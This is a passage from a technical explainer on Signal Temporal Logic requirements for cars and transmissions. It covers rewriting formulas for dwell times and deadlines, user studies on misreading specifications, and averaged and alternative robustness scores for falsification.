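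The engineer can choose a remedy by asking whether the worse signal in a pair should pass at all. If it should not, the formula omits part of the requirement and needs rewriting. For example, a car that touches 106 and drops back to 60 is no use for merging onto a motorway, but it fully passes a test that only has to show the car can reach 100. If both signals should pass and one is merely better, a stricter formula would reject acceptable runs, so the engineer should change the score instead.

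### Rewriting the formula

Each of these rewrites uses ordinary STL and the ordinary score:

- For a stay, replace "eventually, the speed is at least 100" with "eventually, the speed is at least 100 for 2 seconds".
- For an early arrival, move the deadline from 10 seconds to 5. The car that reaches 103 at 2 seconds still scores 3. If the other car has only reached 80 by the new deadline, it scores −20.
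- For a wider safety gap, tighten the threshold, for example from 120 to 118.
- For short close calls, keep the limit of 120 and add that the speed may not exceed 115 for more than 1 second at a stretch. The car that drives at 119 throughout now scores −4, and the car with one brief peak still scores 0.5.

If the formula has a single predicate, tightening its threshold by 2 only subtracts 2 from every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. This has the same effect as requiring a score of at least 2 under the old formula.

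To require the car to stay at speed for 2 seconds, the rewritten formula nests "always" inside "eventually", as in "eventually within 8 seconds, always for the next 2 seconds, the speed is at least 100". The outer window is 8 seconds instead of 10 so that the stay ends by the original deadline. With a 10-second window, the stay could end as late as 12 seconds, and the recording would have to last 12 seconds.

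Suppose two cars have the following speeds, and the first car keeps slowing down after 6 seconds while the second holds 105.

| Time | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 85 | 95 | 105 | 95 | 85 |
| Stay | 85 | 95 | 105 | 105 | 105 |

Both cars score 5 under the original formula. Under the new one, each possible starting time gets the smallest margin over the next 2 seconds, and the score is the largest of these values.

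| Start of the 2 seconds | Spike | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | −15 | −15 |
| 3 s | −5 | −5 |
| 4 s | −15 | 5 |
| Score of the formula | −5 | 5 |

The spike now fails by 5, and this number still has its usual meaning. The car would pass if it drove 5 km/h faster throughout, since its speed would then be 100, 110 and 100 at 3, 4 and 5 seconds.

The new formula distinguishes a spike from a stay, but it gives a 2-second stay and a 6-second stay the same score. It also requires the stay to be uninterrupted, so a car that holds 105 for 6 seconds but dips to 99 after every 1.5 seconds scores −1.

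A requirement on total time is harder to write as a formula, because STL has no operator that adds up time. With 11 samples, "at least three good samples, in any position" is an "or" over the 165 combinations of three samples. The min-max score of this formula is the third-highest margin, so a program can sort the margins instead of evaluating it.

The order of nested operators also matters. "Always within 8 seconds, eventually within 2 seconds" forbids the car from spending more than 2 seconds at a time below 100, so the stay in the example would fail this requirement if the car started from rest.

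Rewriting the formula doesn't help with the last aim in the table. Tightening the oil limit changes which temperature sets the score, but the other temperature then has no effect on it. The simplest remedy is to report a separate score for each requirement, as Halder and colleagues did for traffic rules.

### Whether people notice what a formula leaves out

These rewrites assume that the engineer notices the omission. The experiments on this are discouraging, although some of them concern other logics than STL.

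Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested people's understanding of linear temporal logic, which has "always", "eventually" and "until" but no numbers or time limits. Over two years, they ran three written surveys and a round of interviews with students of an applied logic course and 29 researchers. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence satisfied a formula such as "eventually, always red". Translating English into a formula, as engineers do when writing a requirement, was the most common source of errors.

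In *Right or Wrong* (2024), an analysis of exercises by novices, about 15% of the submissions in first-order and linear temporal logic were too permissive, compared with about 7% in simpler logics. For example, a formula for a stay is too permissive if it omits the duration.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people to check STL specifications for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. Each person judged 30 cases. In each case, they saw a starting position and a specification, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that some plan could meet it and still lose.

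The average participant got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward "valid" and were usually right on valid specifications but usually wrong on those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

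Neither translating the symbols into English nor drawing the specification as a decision tree made a significant difference. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well tended to do better, but they were highly confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed temporal logic is interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

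In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), 55 participants judged specifications as valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to draw example paths before answering, either three winning paths to call a specification valid or one losing path to call it invalid. The average score across all three groups was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The groups that drew paths scored 66% and 67%, not significantly better than the 62% of the group that did not, and took roughly twice as long.

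In the group that got no feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to meet. When the specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that met it. They had understood the formula well enough to follow it, but had not looked for a path that followed it and still lost.

These were grid games, many participants were new to formal methods, and each person had one session, so the results don't show how often a practising engineer overlooks a missing dwell time. They are still a reason to check a formula against bad signals as well as good ones. One of Hurley and colleagues' participants did this by imagining a "suicidal" robot that followed the rules while trying to get caught.

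Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could find such cases by generating varied paths that satisfy the formula with a score close to zero. This would help find misplaced thresholds, but it can miss requirements that the formula omits. The car that touches 106 and drops back to 60 scores 6, higher than the car that holds 105, so it would not be among the lowest-scoring signals that satisfy the formula. The search should also include high-scoring signals that differ in duration and timing.

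Some tools support this kind of checking. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which lets a user write a formula, inspect its scores and example signals, and revise it until it matches the intent. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, found it useful when they formalised dangerous traffic situations. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require the user to write a formula. The user labels example sequences, and the program eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with a label. The method covers linear temporal logic on finite sequences, but asking users to label examples would work here too. If an engineer rejects a brief spike and accepts a longer stay, those labels show that the formula needs a dwell time.

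### Putting earliness and persistence into the score

When the formula is right but the score ranks signals wrongly, the engineer needs a different score. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) extends STL with averaged versions of its temporal operators. Its example is an airbag that has to open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. Ordinary STL gives the same score to an airbag that opens after 1 millisecond and one that opens after 9.99 milliseconds.

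Averaged "eventually" keeps a running record of the best margin so far and averages that record over the window. For a window from 0 to T, its positive score is

(1/T) · ∫₀ᵀ (the highest value of max(0, margin) between 0 and τ) dτ

If the airbag's margin jumps from −1 to 1 when it opens, opening after 1 millisecond scores 0.9 and opening after 9.99 milliseconds scores 0.001. If both cars in the table of aims jump instantly from 80 to their top speeds, the car that reaches 103 at 2 seconds scores 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The one that reaches 105 at 9 seconds scores 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the early car now ranks first.

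The record keeps the best margin so far, so a car that drops back at once scores as much as one that stays. AGM robustness averages the margins themselves in its "eventually", which gives a longer stay a higher score. Under averaged "eventually", a large margin reached late can also outscore a small one reached early. A car that reaches 101 at 1 second scores 0.9, while one that reaches 120 at 9 seconds scores 2.

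To score persistence, Akazaki and Hasuo use averaged "always", which averages the worst margin so far. Their formula combines a strict requirement with a preference, for example that a car stay in first gear for 50 milliseconds and preferably for 10 more. The score is the smaller of the ordinary score over the first 50 milliseconds and the averaged score over the next 10. If the margin is 1 while the car is in first gear, staying there for 52 milliseconds scores 0.2 and staying for 60 scores 1.

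The same construction can rank the stays that tied earlier. The requirement becomes "eventually within 8 seconds, the speed is at least 100 for 2 seconds, and preferably for 3 more". A car that jumps to 105, holds it for 3 seconds and then drops below 100 scores 5/3, or about 1.7, and one that holds 105 for 5 seconds or longer scores 5.

A third formula softens a deadline. An airbag that opens within 5 milliseconds gets the full score, and one that opens between 5 and 10 milliseconds gets a lower score the later it opens. Unlike the other two formulas, this one changes the verdict, because an airbag that opens after 7 milliseconds now passes with a score of 0.6.

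Averaging positive and negative values together could hide a success. If a car's best margin is −20 for 2 seconds and 3 for the next 8, the average is −1.6, although the car met the target. Akazaki and Hasuo therefore compute two scores, one from the positive part of the record and one from the negative part, which here are 2.4 and −4. If the first score is positive, the car met the target.

The falsification tests of the operators used a model of an automatic transmission and allowed up to 1,000 simulations per trial. The table gives the number of trials that found the desired input for the hardest version of each problem.

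| The search looks for an input that | Trials | Original formula | With an averaged operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps the engine below 2000 rpm for 40 s | 100 | 32 | 81 |
| keeps the engine between 3500 and 4500 rpm for 10 s | 100 | 45 | 74 |
| reaches fourth gear within 4 s | 20 | 0 | 17 |
| never stays in third gear for 1 s | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| leaves a newly selected gear within 0.8 s | 20 | 2 | 12 |
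| exceeds 85 km/h within 10 s, with the engine below 4500 rpm | 20 | 12 | 12 |

The gear problems show why this works. The original score has only two values on these problems, so an optimiser cannot distinguish a drive that reaches fourth gear at 5 seconds from one that reaches it at 9. The revised formula adds a preference that the car stay out of fourth gear from 4 to 10 seconds. Reaching it at 9 seconds now scores 0.83 and reaching it at 5 scores 0.17, so the search can approach the 4-second target gradually.

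The last problem did not improve with averaging, possibly because margins in rpm and km/h can still mask each other. It joins a speed limit and an engine condition with "or", and the new operators average only over time, so "and" and "or" still take the smaller and the larger margin. Mehdipour and colleagues criticise the method for keeping the minimum and maximum, and for using an arithmetic mean for both "always" and "eventually".

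### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What the engineer has to add | What remains of the disturbance guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| rewrite the formula | a dwell time, deadline or second threshold | all of it, for the new formula |
| averaged temporal operators | the length of the preferred extension | a lower limit on the tolerance |
| AGM robustness | ranges for normalising every signal | none for "always", whose score can exceed the tolerance |
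| one score per requirement | priorities or weights, if a program has to choose | all of it, for each requirement |

A longer formula can make planning slower. Suppose a planner samples once per second and uses a yes/no variable for each number that a minimum or maximum could select. The original "eventually" takes a maximum over 11 samples, which needs 11 variables. The formula for a stay takes a minimum over three samples at each of nine starting times, then a maximum over the nine results, which needs 36. A planner that maximises the score can leave out the variables for the minima, but the number of variables still grows quickly with a long window and a high sampling rate.

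Akazaki and Hasuo's averaged scores for earliness and persistence keep part of the disturbance guarantee because they never exceed the min-max score of the original formula. The earliness score averages the best margin so far, which cannot exceed the best margin in the whole window, and the persistence score takes a minimum that includes the original score. If margins are distances, a score of 0.5 still means that the signal tolerates any uniform disturbance smaller than 0.5. The true tolerance may be much larger, though. For the car that reaches 105 at 9 seconds, it is 5.

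Computing time is a smaller concern. Akazaki and Hasuo's algorithm takes time proportional to the length of the signal, as the ordinary one does, provided the formula does not nest one averaged operator inside another. In the table's third-gear and 0.8-second problems, each simulation and its scoring took about one and a half times as long as with the ordinary score, but the search needed far fewer simulations.

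A new score can also stop matching the verdict. Chen and colleagues' general framework for STL scores gives simple conditions that prevent this. The designer splits each margin into a positive and a negative part. For the positive part, "and" and "always" must return zero whenever any input is zero, and "or" and "eventually" must return zero when all inputs are zero. The reverse applies to the negative part. Adding the margins is therefore safe for a passing "eventually" but not for a passing "always".

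With these conditions they found a mistake in a published score that adds values over time. Their counterexample has the samples 1, 3 and −5, and the formula is the negation of "x is at least 0 until it is at least 2". The second sample satisfies the "until", so the formula is false, yet its score is +8. The "until" has three candidate moments, with shortfalls of 1, 0 and 7. One moment without a shortfall is enough to satisfy it, but the score adds all three shortfalls, and the negation turns the total into +8.

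Soundness alone does not make a score useful. Chen and colleagues also tested a score that uses the minimum for every operator. It meets their conditions, but it stayed at zero throughout the search, which found no counterexample on any of five benchmarks.

They then compared six sound scores on nine requirements for the automatic transmission, with ten runs for each and at most 300 simulations per run. Min-max found a counterexample in 87 of the 90 runs. A score that multiplies margins for "and" and adds them for "or" found one in 75. In other tests, such products came close to the largest and smallest numbers the computer can represent. A score that keeps the minimum for "and" and adds the positive margins for "or" and "eventually" did best, with 89. This score can also distinguish a stay from a spike, but its value depends on the sampling rate, because doubling the samples during a stay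 roughly doubles the sum.

The difference between 87 and 89 is too small to justify preferring either score, and no score did best on every requirement. Chen and colleagues advise engineers to try several. Doing so is fairly safe for falsification, because a program can recompute the min-max score of any counterexample from the recorded signal without running another simulation.
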